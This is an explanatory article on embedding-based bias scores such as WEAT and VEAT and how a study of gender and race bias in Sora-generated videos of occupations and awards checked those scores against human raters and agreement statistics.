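# Checking embedding-based bias scores against human raters: direction and magnitude for occupations and awards

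## What an embedding association score is

An embedding association score is a number that researchers use to measure bias in an AI model or its output. It compares an item, such as a word, photograph or video, with two groups of examples and shows which group the item resembles more, and by how much. To calculate the score, a model turns every item into a list of numbers, and the score depends on the angles between those lists. For example, a researcher can use it to check whether AI-generated videos of doctors are closer to videos of men or videos of women.

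Researchers first built embedding association scores for words, in 2016 and 2017. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) extended them to video, using the output of Sora, OpenAI's system for making videos from written prompts. The study covered 17 occupations and 7 awards and measured whether the videos leaned towards men or women, and towards European Americans or African Americans. The researchers also asked people to count who appeared in the videos, and reported that the counts and scores agreed on direction. How much that agreement shows depends on how each measurement works.

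### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word, an image or a video. The list can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension for each number. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms, derived from records of which words occur near each other in 840 billion words of web text. Words that occur in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions.

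The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and |u| is the length of the arrow u. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of about 0.71, and so do (1, 0) and (2, 2), because the cosine doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths.

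A cosine similarity of 0.71 has no meaning outside the model that produced it. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, conceded that these similarities "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". They thought this did not matter for their purpose because they relied only on comparisons, such as whether "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman". They added that even such a comparison suggests a stereotype but does not come close to proving one.

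### CLIP

Word embeddings cannot represent a video, so Sun and colleagues used CLIP, a family of models that places images and text in one shared embedding space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Training uses batches of N image–text pairs. Each step computes the cosine similarity of every image in the batch with every text, which covers N true pairs and N² − N mismatched ones. The training objective treats matching each image to one of the N texts, and each text to one of the N images, as a multiple-choice question with one right answer. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that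 of mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step set 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion mismatched ones. CLIP scales each embedding to length 1 before the comparison, so the dot product equals the cosine, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

Any information CLIP encodes about gender or race is there because it helped match pictures with captions. CLIP was not explicitly taught what either is or trained to judge them. Its training objective also compares images only with texts, so a score that compares one video with another uses a kind of similarity that training shaped only indirectly.

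CLIP is also a family of models. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of different sizes and kept the training data private. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that other groups have since trained open versions on public data, some on a reconstruction of the original collection and some on LAION, a public dataset filtered using the original CLIP. Different versions will produce different embeddings for the same video. In their methods section, Sun and colleagues name only "the CLIP image encoder", without specifying which version.

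### From reaction times to videos

The association tests derive from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The IAT measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Participants sort faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the speed difference as a sign of how closely a person associates the concepts, and they use the same procedure with social groups.

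Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted the design to word embeddings in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which *Science* published in 2017. They kept the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, on the assumption that a short reaction time and a small angle both reflect nearness in meaning. They used whole lists because single words have several senses, which makes any one comparison noisy. They reported finding every bias they looked for from the psychological literature in the embeddings.

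The analogy between WEAT and the IAT is limited. An IAT measures individuals, and its effect size reflects variation among them. An embedding combines the writing of many people and contains no individuals to compare, so WEAT uses words in place of subjects. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who invented WEAT, therefore warned that their effect sizes and p-values mean something entirely different from those of an IAT. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds the objection that text records both what people openly assert and what they unconsciously associate, so a WEAT score mixes explicit and implicit bias.

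Later versions of the test applied the same formula to different kinds of items. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) applied the test to whole sentences. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, built the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) and ran it on two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Sun and colleagues later built the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT). To embed a five-second video, they took a frame every quarter of a second, ran the 20 frames through CLIP and averaged the results. They thought a plain average was good enough because their videos had simple backgrounds and little movement.

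All four tests in the table below include a comparison of flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant things as the reference sets. A positive effect size means that flowers are more strongly associated with pleasant things than insects are.

| Test | Items | Basis of the score | Effect size, flowers against insects | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAT (1998) | Words shown to 32 people | Reaction time | 1.35 | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
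| WEAT (2017) | Words | Cosine, GloVe | 1.50 | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
| iEAT (2021) | Images | Cosine, iGPT | 0.34 | Steed and Caliskan |
| iEAT (2021) | Images | Cosine, SimCLRv2 | 1.69 | Steed and Caliskan |
| VEAT (2026) | Sora videos | Cosine, CLIP | 1.54 | Sun and colleagues |

In the two iEAT rows, the same pictures gave 0.34 with one model and 1.69 with another, so the closeness of 1.35, 1.50 and 1.54 may not mean that the effect's size was replicated. Steed and Caliskan state that readers can compare their effect sizes with human IAT results in sign but not in magnitude.

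WEAT and iEAT test the embedding model itself. If GloVe places flowers near pleasant words, that reflects GloVe and the text it was trained on. VEAT instead uses CLIP to measure associations in Sora's videos, so any association CLIP has absorbed can affect the score. The scores therefore need an outside check, such as human ratings. *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (Caliskan, 2023) reviews tests in which CLIP and two similar models associated words for a collective in-group more strongly with White faces than with Asian, Black or Latino faces.

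### The score for a single item

Let E be the embedding of one item, for example a video of a doctor. Let A and B be two reference sets (the papers call them attribute sets), for example the embeddings of 30 videos of men and 30 videos of women. Write a for a member of A and b for a member of B. The association score is

s(E, A, B) = mean of cos(E, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(E, b) over all b in B

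If the doctor video has an average cosine of 0.80 with the videos of men and 0.77 with the videos of women, then s = 0.03. The sign of s gives the direction (positive is closer to A, negative is closer to B), and its distance from zero is the magnitude. Which set is called A is a convention, and swapping the two only flips the sign. In the Sora study, a positive gender score means closer to men, and a positive race score means closer to European Americans.

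A little algebra shows what the score responds to. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that each cosine becomes a dot product. The mean cosine of E with the members of A is then the dot product of E with their average, m(A), and likewise for B, so that

s(E, A, B) = E · (m(A) − m(B))

The score measures a video's position along the line in embedding space from the average video of a woman to the average video of a man. Gender is presumably the main difference along that line, but any other feature that differs on average between the two reference sets also contributes to it, such as hair length, clothing, apparent age or lighting. A doctor's coat can therefore shift a video's score in either direction even when the same person is wearing it.

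### Two targets and the permutation test

In its original form the test compares two sets of items, X and Y, called targets. X might hold the embeddings of flower videos and Y those of insect videos, with pleasant and unpleasant scenes as A and B. The effect size is

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores of all items in X and Y together. (Just above this formula Sun and colleagues define a mean over B where they need the mean over Y, evidently a slip.) Dividing by σ turns a difference in cosines, which has no natural unit, into a number of standard deviations. Since σ covers both sets at once, a wide gap between them also widens σ, and with sets of equal size d cannot exceed 2. The authors nonetheless borrow the customary labels for Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups: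 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A large d can arise by luck when the sets are small. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) gives this as the reason for the permutation test that accompanies the effect size: random splits of the same items should not yield equally large values. The test statistic is a difference of sums,

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

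To run the test, a researcher pools the items of X and Y, divides the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each division (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions that beat the real one:

p = Pr[ s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) ]

Suppose X holds three videos with scores 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, and Y holds three with scores −0.01, −0.03 and −0.05. The means are 0.01 and −0.03, a difference of 0.04. The standard deviation of all six scores is about 0.028, so d is about 1.4, far above the threshold for "large". There are 20 ways to split six videos into two groups of three. No split gives a larger difference than the real one, so p is 0 under the strict inequality. One other split, which swaps the two videos that scored −0.01, gives the same difference. If ties count, p is therefore 2 in 20, or 0.10, which is not significant at the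 usual threshold of 0.05.

With 30 videos in each set, ties matter little, but there are more than 10¹⁷ divisions, too many to list, so software has to sample them. The *Supplementary Materials* to the 2019 sentence study describe two ways to do this, neither of which changes d. The code behind the *Science* paper drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to the results and calculated p from the curve. The sentence study did not use a curve, because its data were not always normally distributed, and it also counted ties.

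### One target

An occupation such as doctor has no natural opposite to serve as Y, so for occupations and awards Sun and colleagues used a single-target version, SC-VEAT (single-category VEAT), with one set of videos X and two reference sets. Most of their findings about Sora depend on SC-VEAT, but its formula is incomplete. They print an equation for the sum of s(x, A, B) over X and describe the effect size only in words, as the average similarity difference compared with its "standard deviation across all items in X". The version in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has the same wording and also gives no formula for the denominator.

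Taken literally, the words amount to

d = mean of s(x, A, B) over X / standard deviation of s(x, A, B) over X

This is the ordinary standardised mean for a single group. *Mean Differences*, a statistics guide, gives the general form as (M − C) / S, where M is the sample mean, C is a chosen constant and S is the sample standard deviation. Here C is 0.

The three earlier videos, with scores 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, have a mean score of 0.01. Their deviations from the mean are 0.02, 0 and −0.02, and the squares of these add up to 0.0008. Dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives 0.0004, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.02. The standardised score is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5, a medium lean towards A. Dividing by n = 3 instead would give a standard deviation of about 0.016 and a score of 0.61. The code for the 2017 test used n − 1, according to the supplement to the sentence study. For sets of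 30, using n instead changes d by less than 2 per cent.

The choice of values for the standard deviation matters more. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had already introduced a single-target test for words, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which Caliskan later presented as the single-category WEAT. For a word w, it divides s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of the cosines between w and every word in A and B. That denominator measures how much w's similarity varies across the reference words, whereas the wording in the video paper describes variation across the items being scored.

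The two denominators can give very different effect sizes. Suppose one video has cosines of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 with three videos of men, and 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75 with three videos of women. Its score s is 0.03, the standard deviation of the six cosines is about 0.024, and the word-style effect size is about 1.2. The formula described for SC-VEAT is undefined for a single video, because one score has no spread. For a set of 30 nearly identical videos, it could give an enormous effect size, because their scores would barely vary. Both denominators are positive, so the choice between them doesn't affect the direction of a set's effect size. Comparing magnitudes between the word studies and the video study, however, requires knowing which denominator the program used, which can be checked in the code that Sun and colleagues list as public.

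Sun and colleagues' description of the significance test for SC-VEAT has a similar gap. They propose to permute the elements of X and build "an appropriate null distribution", but reordering a single set changes neither its sum nor its mean, so the test needs another step to produce scores for comparison. In the single-word test, the researcher pools the reference examples in A and B, redivides them at random, and counts how often the redivided sets give a higher score than the original ones. Sun and colleagues may have done the same with videos.

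The single-target form also keeps any offset shared by both targets, which the two-target form cancels by subtracting one target's mean from the other's. For example, CLIP might place all videos of faces slightly nearer to the male reference set, for reasons unrelated to who appears in them. This is one reason a single-target score of zero may not correspond to equal numbers of men and women.

### What a score can be compared with

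Researchers have held association scores up against three kinds of outside evidence, and they often describe all three as validation.

In a headcount, people watch the 30 generated doctor videos, label each one with the gender they perceive, and add up the labels. The totals show whether the system depicts doctors mostly as men or mostly as women, which is what most readers take a gender score to mean.

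Labour and laureate statistics describe people in the real world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender scores of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each occupation, as reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. Sun and colleagues made the same comparison for their Sora videos, and used lists of Nobel and Turing laureates for the awards. A high correlation means that the scores rank occupations in roughly the same order as the employment figures, but it doesn't show who appears in the videos. A generator could show every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, exaggerating the gender imbalance in both professions, and the scores would still correlate well with employment figures.

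Embedding scores can be compared with people's stereotypes, which are usually measured with the IAT. Steed and Caliskan treat IAT results as the ground truth for their image test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) asked crowd workers about associations that an algorithm had found in three sets of word embeddings, and the associations largely matched the stereotypes the workers reported. Sun and colleagues used a related standard, comparing their scores for ten kinds of scene, including lakes, rainbows and garbage dumps, with people's pleasantness ratings of photographs. Agreement with these human responses suggests that the embedding has picked up attitudes people share, but it doesn't show how well the embedding registers the gender of a face.

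The association score for Sora's videos of doctors was −0.04, which is almost neutral, but human evaluators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos. Someone with only the score would have concluded that the videos were balanced by gender. Checking the score against employment data, in which 36.7 per cent of US doctors were women in 2024, would not have revealed the mistake, because only people looking at the videos could tell how many showed men.

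Checking scores against human raters had no obvious place when the scores were for words, because a word such as "doctor" has no face for a rater to classify. Generated videos do show faces, and the harm that Sun and colleagues worry about, that some groups go missing from prestigious roles, comes about through what viewers see. People's judgements are therefore the closest thing to a direct measurement of the quantity that the score approximates. However, raters can report only the group they perceive, and different raters may perceive it differently. No one can read a person's gender or racial identity from looks alone, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and the people in generated videos have no such identity.

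## What human raters are asked and how far they agree

When researchers check association scores against human raters, the result depends on the task they give the raters. Raters can name the group a person in a picture seems to belong to, judge how similar two pictures are, or place a face on a scale.

### Three kinds of question

A labelling item might read "What gender do you perceive this person to be?" with the answers man, woman and can't tell. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) audited images of five occupations made by two commercial generators. Its raters chose male, female or ambiguous for gender, and one of seven answers for race or ethnicity. Each answer records a perceived group, so adding up the answers gives a headcount for each group.

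A similarity item might read "How alike are these two people, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely)?" The answer measures overall resemblance, which makes it the nearest human counterpart to cosine similarity. A researcher could build a human association score by taking a doctor video's average rated similarity to videos of men and subtracting its average rated similarity to videos of women. But raters decide for themselves what counts as resemblance, and a white coat or a smile may matter as much as gender, so similarity ratings don't show how many of the doctors looked like men.

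A trait item asks for an impression. In *Immigration documentation statuses evoke racialized faceism in mental representations*, each participant rated faces on a single trait, such as how trustworthy or how American they looked, on a nine-point scale. The researchers showed 45 of the 150 faces twice to check whether participants rated them consistently. Trait ratings measure the attitudes and stereotypes that a face evokes, so they suit a test of whether videos of one group look more pleasant than videos of another. However, one person's 6 may be another's 7. *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements* avoided this problem in one experiment by showing two faces and asking which looked more dominant or trustworthy.

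Raters also use a scale for skin tone, but they match a face to a numbered set of colours instead of reporting an impression of character. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which several recent studies use, has ten tones from light to dark.

### Perceived group and identity

Labelling questions are open to the objection, noted earlier, that appearance cannot reveal identity. Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, accept this outright and describe their labels as products of the raters' own assumptions about gender. For race, survey data show how wide the gap can be. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* used a survey of 23,010 US prisoners, who gave their own race and then the race they thought others would assign to them. The two answers differed for 12 per cent of White respondents,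 16 per cent of Black respondents and 63 per cent of Latino respondents. (These figures reflect what people believe about others' perceptions. No observer labelled them.)

The usual reply is that the ratings are meant to measure perception. If viewers see ninety-five men among a hundred generated engineers, they have watched a film world with almost no female engineers, regardless of anyone's identity. This reply seems right for generated people, who have no identity to misdescribe. It is weaker for photographs of real people, because a wrong label can misgender someone. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) acknowledges this harm.

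The reply also leaves the choice of categories open to criticism. Raters offered only "man" or "woman" cannot give another answer, but adding an option may change little, since less than 1 per cent of the human gender labels in FACET, a dataset of labelled photographs, are "nonbinary". That figure measures how often raters use the label and is weak evidence of how many people in the photographs are nonbinary.

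If perception is the target, a label is right or wrong only relative to an audience. In the rest of this section, "correct" means the label that most of the intended viewers would give.

### Choices in the design

Studies often use three raters per item. Bansal and colleagues used three for each generated image and took the majority answer, as Sun and colleagues later did for a supplementary set of videos. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar had seven people label 200 images for *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), Matias, Lobo and colleagues had one expert label all 3,564 people in their dataset and two others label a subset of 1,000. Having one expert label everyone keeps the labels consistent, but any habit in how that expert labels affects the whole dataset.

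Ordered scales allow other ways to combine answers. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) took the median rating, while *Predictors of Biracial adolescent racial self‐categorization when confronted with monoracist demographic forms* averaged the scores of at least three raters. The four raters in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* worked alone, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Discussion can catch mistakes, but it also lets a confident rater sway the others, so agreement should be calculated from the labels the raters gave before discussing them.

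A "can't tell" option spares raters from guessing, and guesses about an unclear face may well follow the stereotype of the occupation. But researchers then have to decide what to do with the undecided items. Bansal and colleagues left them out and calculated bias as

(men − women) / (men + women)

Suppose raters see four men and one woman in nine images and can't judge the other four. The formula gives 0.6, a strong lean towards men, although raters saw a man in fewer than half of the images. Bansal and colleagues had a version of this problem with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which often put several people in one picture, so raters could not assign a single gender.

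Knowing the prompt or the hypothesis may also push raters' gender labels towards the stereotype. Someone who has just read "engineer", for example, may label an ambiguous face as a man. Bansal and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both asked raters whether each item matched its prompt, which requires knowing the prompt. A researcher can avoid both problems by having a separate group judge whether items match their prompts and by not telling the people who label gender what result is expected.

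Finally, raters can label each item or give one count for the whole set. Counting is faster, but it hides disagreement. Two raters may both report men in 27 of 30 videos but disagree about six of them, if each picked a different three as the ones without men. Counts also can't show whether the videos with the highest association scores are the ones in which people saw men. Sun and colleagues asked for counts in their main comparison on occupations and awards.

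### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both answer "man" nearly every time will agree often even if neither looks at the screen. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic that corrects for chance. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the general form of kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

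Cohen's kappa is the version for two raters. Pe is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each category and adding up the products. For example, two raters label 100 engineer videos. Both see a man in 89 and a woman in 1. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater sees a woman in 5 of those. Each rater therefore answers "man" 94 times and "woman" 6 times, so Pe = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. They agree on 90 per cent of the videos, but kappa is only (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The table adds a mirror-image set of nurse videos and then pools the two sets.

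| Videos | Both "man" | Both "woman" | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers | 89 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |
| 100 nurses | 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |
| All 200 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Pooling the occupations raises kappa from 0.11 to 0.80 without changing any labels. A kappa for gender is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many men and women the raters saw and whether the researchers pooled occupations. If both raters label the person in every video a man, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 1 and kappa is undefined.

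Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe high agreement with a low kappa as a well-known paradox and warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. The low kappa still carries some information here. At least one rater saw a woman in 11 of the engineer videos, but both raters did in only one of those 11. Although each rater counted 94 men, their labels don't reliably identify which videos show women.

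Geijer and colleagues describe an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.89 for the engineer videos. The choice of statistic can matter as much with real data. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, one set of ratings scored 0.88 on AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales, but 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two measures. For labels with two categories, reporting the full table of answers is better still.

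Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree:

Pᵢ = sum over categories of x(x − 1) / (J(J − 1))

Here J is the number of raters and x is the number who chose a given category for item i. With three raters and two categories, Pᵢ is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. Po is the average of Pᵢ over all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels. If all three raters label 27 of 30 videos "man" and split two to one in favour of "man" on the other three, Po is 0.93, but Fleiss' kappa is slightly below zero.

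Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing answers, and on an ordered scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Matias and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.935 for skin tone, although raters chose exactly the same tone only 38.8 per cent of the time. They were within one step of each other in 88 per cent of cases.

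Alpha is high partly because the second and third raters labelled 100 people from each of the ten tones. Suppose disagreement is measured as the squared distance between two ratings, and averages 1 for ratings of the same person. If ratings are spread evenly over ten tones, the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random is 16.5, and alpha is 1 − 1/16.5, or 0.94. If they are spread evenly over only four neighbouring tones, that average is 2.5 and alpha falls to 0.60. Like kappa, alpha depends on the mix of people in the pictures as well as on the raters.

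Published agreement on gender is generally high. Seshadri and colleagues found an alpha of 0.948. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, the same four raters judged gender and race in the same images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. The two values are hard to compare exactly because race had more categories, but lower agreement on race would be expected if race is harder to judge by eye.

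### Majority votes and shared errors

Taking a majority vote removes much of the error that raters make independently. If three raters are each correct 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two are correct is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

In a set of 30 videos, one rater would mislabel three on average, while a majority vote of three such raters would mislabel fewer than one. With five raters, the majority would be correct 99.1 per cent of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy for faces that most raters get wrong. If each rater has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, a majority of three is correct 35 per cent of the time.

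The 97.2 per cent figure also depends on raters making errors independently. Suppose that 8 per cent of the videos mislead every rater, perhaps because all of them have read the prompt, and that errors on the other videos are independent. Each rater is still correct 90 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of three is now correct only 91.9 per cent of the time, and adding raters cannot raise this above 92 per cent. Meanwhile, the agreement between any two raters rises from 82 to 96 per cent, because they agree on every video that misleads them. Shared errors can therefore raise an agreement statistic, which cannot be used to detect them.

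Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, measured the skin of eight subjects with a calibrated sensor and had 1,523 people rate their skin tone from photographs. At equal measured lightness, raters placed Black subjects about two steps darker than White subjects on ten-step scales. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this bias, and the lightness of the photographs did not explain it.

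A majority vote would not have reduced the two-step gap, even though the raters were consistent, with intraclass correlations (an agreement measure for numerical ratings, with a maximum of 1) between 0.81 and 0.92. The result comes from only four Black and four White subjects, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other faces. The gap is an error if the researcher wants to know skin colour, but not if the aim is to record how dark a person looks to viewers.

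### Who does the rating

The rater's own race mattered much less in the same study. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than White raters. The survey's background color had a larger effect. In a companion experiment, people rating their own skin chose tones 0.7 to 1.1 steps lighter when the scale appeared on white instead of grey.

The raters' country matters more for racial labels. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed the same photographs to 80 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States and asked them to choose among Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Mixed and White. The table shows how often their choices matched the race the photographed person had reported.

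| Students in | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

Swedish students labelled Latino faces as Middle Eastern 42 per cent of the time, and Japanese students labelled Black faces as Latino 22.5 per cent of the time. Osanami Törngren and colleagues connect these answers with local minorities, such as Syrians and Iraqis in Sweden and Brazilians in Japan. The samples were small and came from one university in each country. The students could also choose Middle Eastern or Mixed, which were not among the self-reported groups, and this probably lowered the match rates. But the researchers had picked faces whose self-reported race matched how earlier US raters saw them, so a less selective set might well have produced more disagreement.

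A count of Black or Latino people could therefore depend on the country where a team recruits its raters, even if raters from the same country agree well with each other. A count of White people would probably vary less, which is somewhat reassuring for the Sora study, since its raters counted European Americans. Bansal and colleagues list their reliance on raters from the United States and Britain as a limitation.

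Background affects some kinds of judgement more than others. People tend to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements* predicted a similar pattern in trait ratings by East Asian and White participants but did not find one.

Some studies give raters reference examples to reduce disagreement. *DebiasPI* (2025), a study of generated images, gave raters a male and a female public figure as examples for each of nine racial categories. Such examples may well raise agreement, but they teach raters the researchers' idea of each category, so the labels may be a poorer guide to what an untrained viewer would see.

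## The test on generated videos of occupations and award winners

Sun and colleagues generated 3,660 videos with Sora, in 122 sets of 30. Of these sets, 72 cover 24 occupations and awards, each with one ordinary prompt and two that asked for unbiased output. Most of the other sets were reference groups, such as men and women, or material for other tests, such as flowers and insects.

*Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) assessed gender bias in Sora a year before Sun and colleagues' study, which they call the first to quantify such biases in video. In March 2025 WIRED reviewed hundreds of Sora videos and found that pilots, chief executives and professors appeared as men. Sun and colleagues added an embedding score for each subject and checked that score against human judgments.

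### The videos

The ordinary prompts for occupations and awards all had the same form, for example "A video of the face of a doctor on a gray background". The researchers asked for a face on a plain background so that the frame would contain little except the person. Sora had no public API (an interface through which software can send requests) at the time, so they typed in the prompts and downloaded the videos by hand. They kept Sora's default settings and its minimum length of five seconds. As described earlier, CLIP then turned 20 frames from each video into one averaged embedding.

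Prompts that included the word "working" produced videos more strongly associated with men, so the scores below describe Sora's responses to one particular wording.

The researchers took occupations that earlier work on image bias had studied, five for each of four groups.

| Associated group | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Men | Airline pilot, doctor, engineer, security guard, software developer |
| Women | Elementary school teacher, housekeeper, librarian, nurse, secretary |
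| Black people | Bus driver, cashier, janitor, postal service worker, security guard |
| White people | Doctor, engineer, lawyer, postsecondary teacher, scientist |

Doctor, engineer and security guard each appear twice, which leaves 17 distinct occupations. The awards were the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award for computer science. The researchers classed the Turing Award and the Nobel Prizes in chemistry, physics, medicine and economics as STEM awards, and the literature and peace prizes as non-STEM.

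White workers held more than half of the jobs in all five "Black-associated" occupations in the 2024 US employment figures that Sun and colleagues used. Black workers' share ranged from 14.2 per cent (cashiers) to 27.5 per cent (security guards). Secretaries, who are on the women's list, were more often Black (19.3 per cent) than janitors or cashiers.

### The scores

All five White-associated occupations leaned towards European Americans, with a mean effect size of 0.93. So did all five Black-associated occupations, with a mean of 0.27. The positive scores for Black-associated occupations don't establish that Sora leaves Black people out of jobs they often hold, because videos that matched the US workforce would also show more White than Black bus drivers.

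The race scores are also ambiguous. The researchers generated reference videos of European American men, European American women, African American men and African American women, but used no prompt that named only a race. They don't explain how they combined these videos into one reference set for each race. If the mix of men and women differed between the two reference sets, the race score would partly measure gender.

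All five STEM awards had effect sizes above 0.2 for both gender and race, so their videos leaned towards men and European Americans. The Peace Prize had negative scores on both, which indicates a lean towards women and African Americans, but its gender score was −0.10, within the range of −0.2 to 0.2 that Sun and colleagues treat as neutral. Across occupations and awards, the scores also correlated strongly with the make-up of the workforce and of past laureates.

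The study also measured how pleasant the videos of each group were, using reference videos generated from words such as "love" and "murder". European Americans were more associated with pleasantness than African Americans (d = 1.13), and women more than men (d = 1.07). African American women scored well above European American men (d = 1.35) and did not differ significantly from European American women (d = 0.24). The headcounts of men and European Americans described below have no bearing on these results because they don't measure pleasantness.

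The two other versions of each occupation and award prompt included an instruction borrowed from work on language models: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", with "response" replacing "output" in one version. Both versions moved scores towards women and African Americans, whichever way the original videos had leaned. The Peace Prize's gender score went from −0.10 to −0.23 with "response" and −0.26 with "output". Race scores for janitors, postal workers and security guards changed from positive to negative.

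Sun and colleagues conclude that such instructions can make bias worse when a job is already associated with a disadvantaged group, but they don't say whether anyone counted the people in these extra sets. Without counts, a janitor score that falls from slightly positive to slightly negative could mean that Sora went from showing too few Black janitors to a fair share, or from a fair share to too many.

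### The human count

To check the scores, Sun and colleagues asked people to count how many individuals in each occupation and award set looked like men and how many looked European American. They then compared the direction of each score with the counts. A positive gender score should go with "a higher number of men", and a positive race score with a higher number of European Americans. If raters counted only the sets with ordinary prompts, there are 48 possible comparisons, two for each of the 24 sets.

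The researchers do not state what the number should be higher than. For gender, the natural reading is that men should outnumber women, which means at least 16 men in a set of 30 single-person videos. Race is harder because the score compares only two groups, while the videos may show others. A set with 14 European Americans, 6 African Americans and 10 Asian people should get a positive score, even though fewer than half of the people are European American. Counting only European Americans therefore would not show whether the score had the right sign.

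Sun and colleagues report in one sentence that the human evaluations "align with the directionality" of the CLIP results. They provide no table of the counts and do not report how many comparisons matched, how many people did the counting or how well those people agreed. A footnote in the main text limits the claim to occupations and awards "exhibiting significant biases".

The text doesn't list which sets those are, but a rough estimate is possible. If the effect size d is the mean score divided by the standard deviation, an ordinary t-test on 30 videos is significant at the 0.05 level when d is above about 0.37 or below about -0.37. By that standard, the White-associated occupations would be significant on average, but the Peace Prize's gender score would not, nor would a Black-associated occupation with the group's mean race score of 0.27. Sun and colleagues used their own permutation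 test, so their cut-off may have been different. Any such cut-off still removes the sets with scores near zero, where the sign is most likely to be wrong.

The table below brings together the scores given in the text and captions for ordinary prompts, along with the human counts.

| Video set | Score | Effect size (d) | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five White-associated occupations | Race | 0.93 on average | Not printed |
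| Five Black-associated occupations | Race | 0.27 on average | Not printed |
| Five STEM awards | Gender and race | Above 0.2 | Not printed |
| Nobel Peace Prize | Gender | −0.10 | Not printed |
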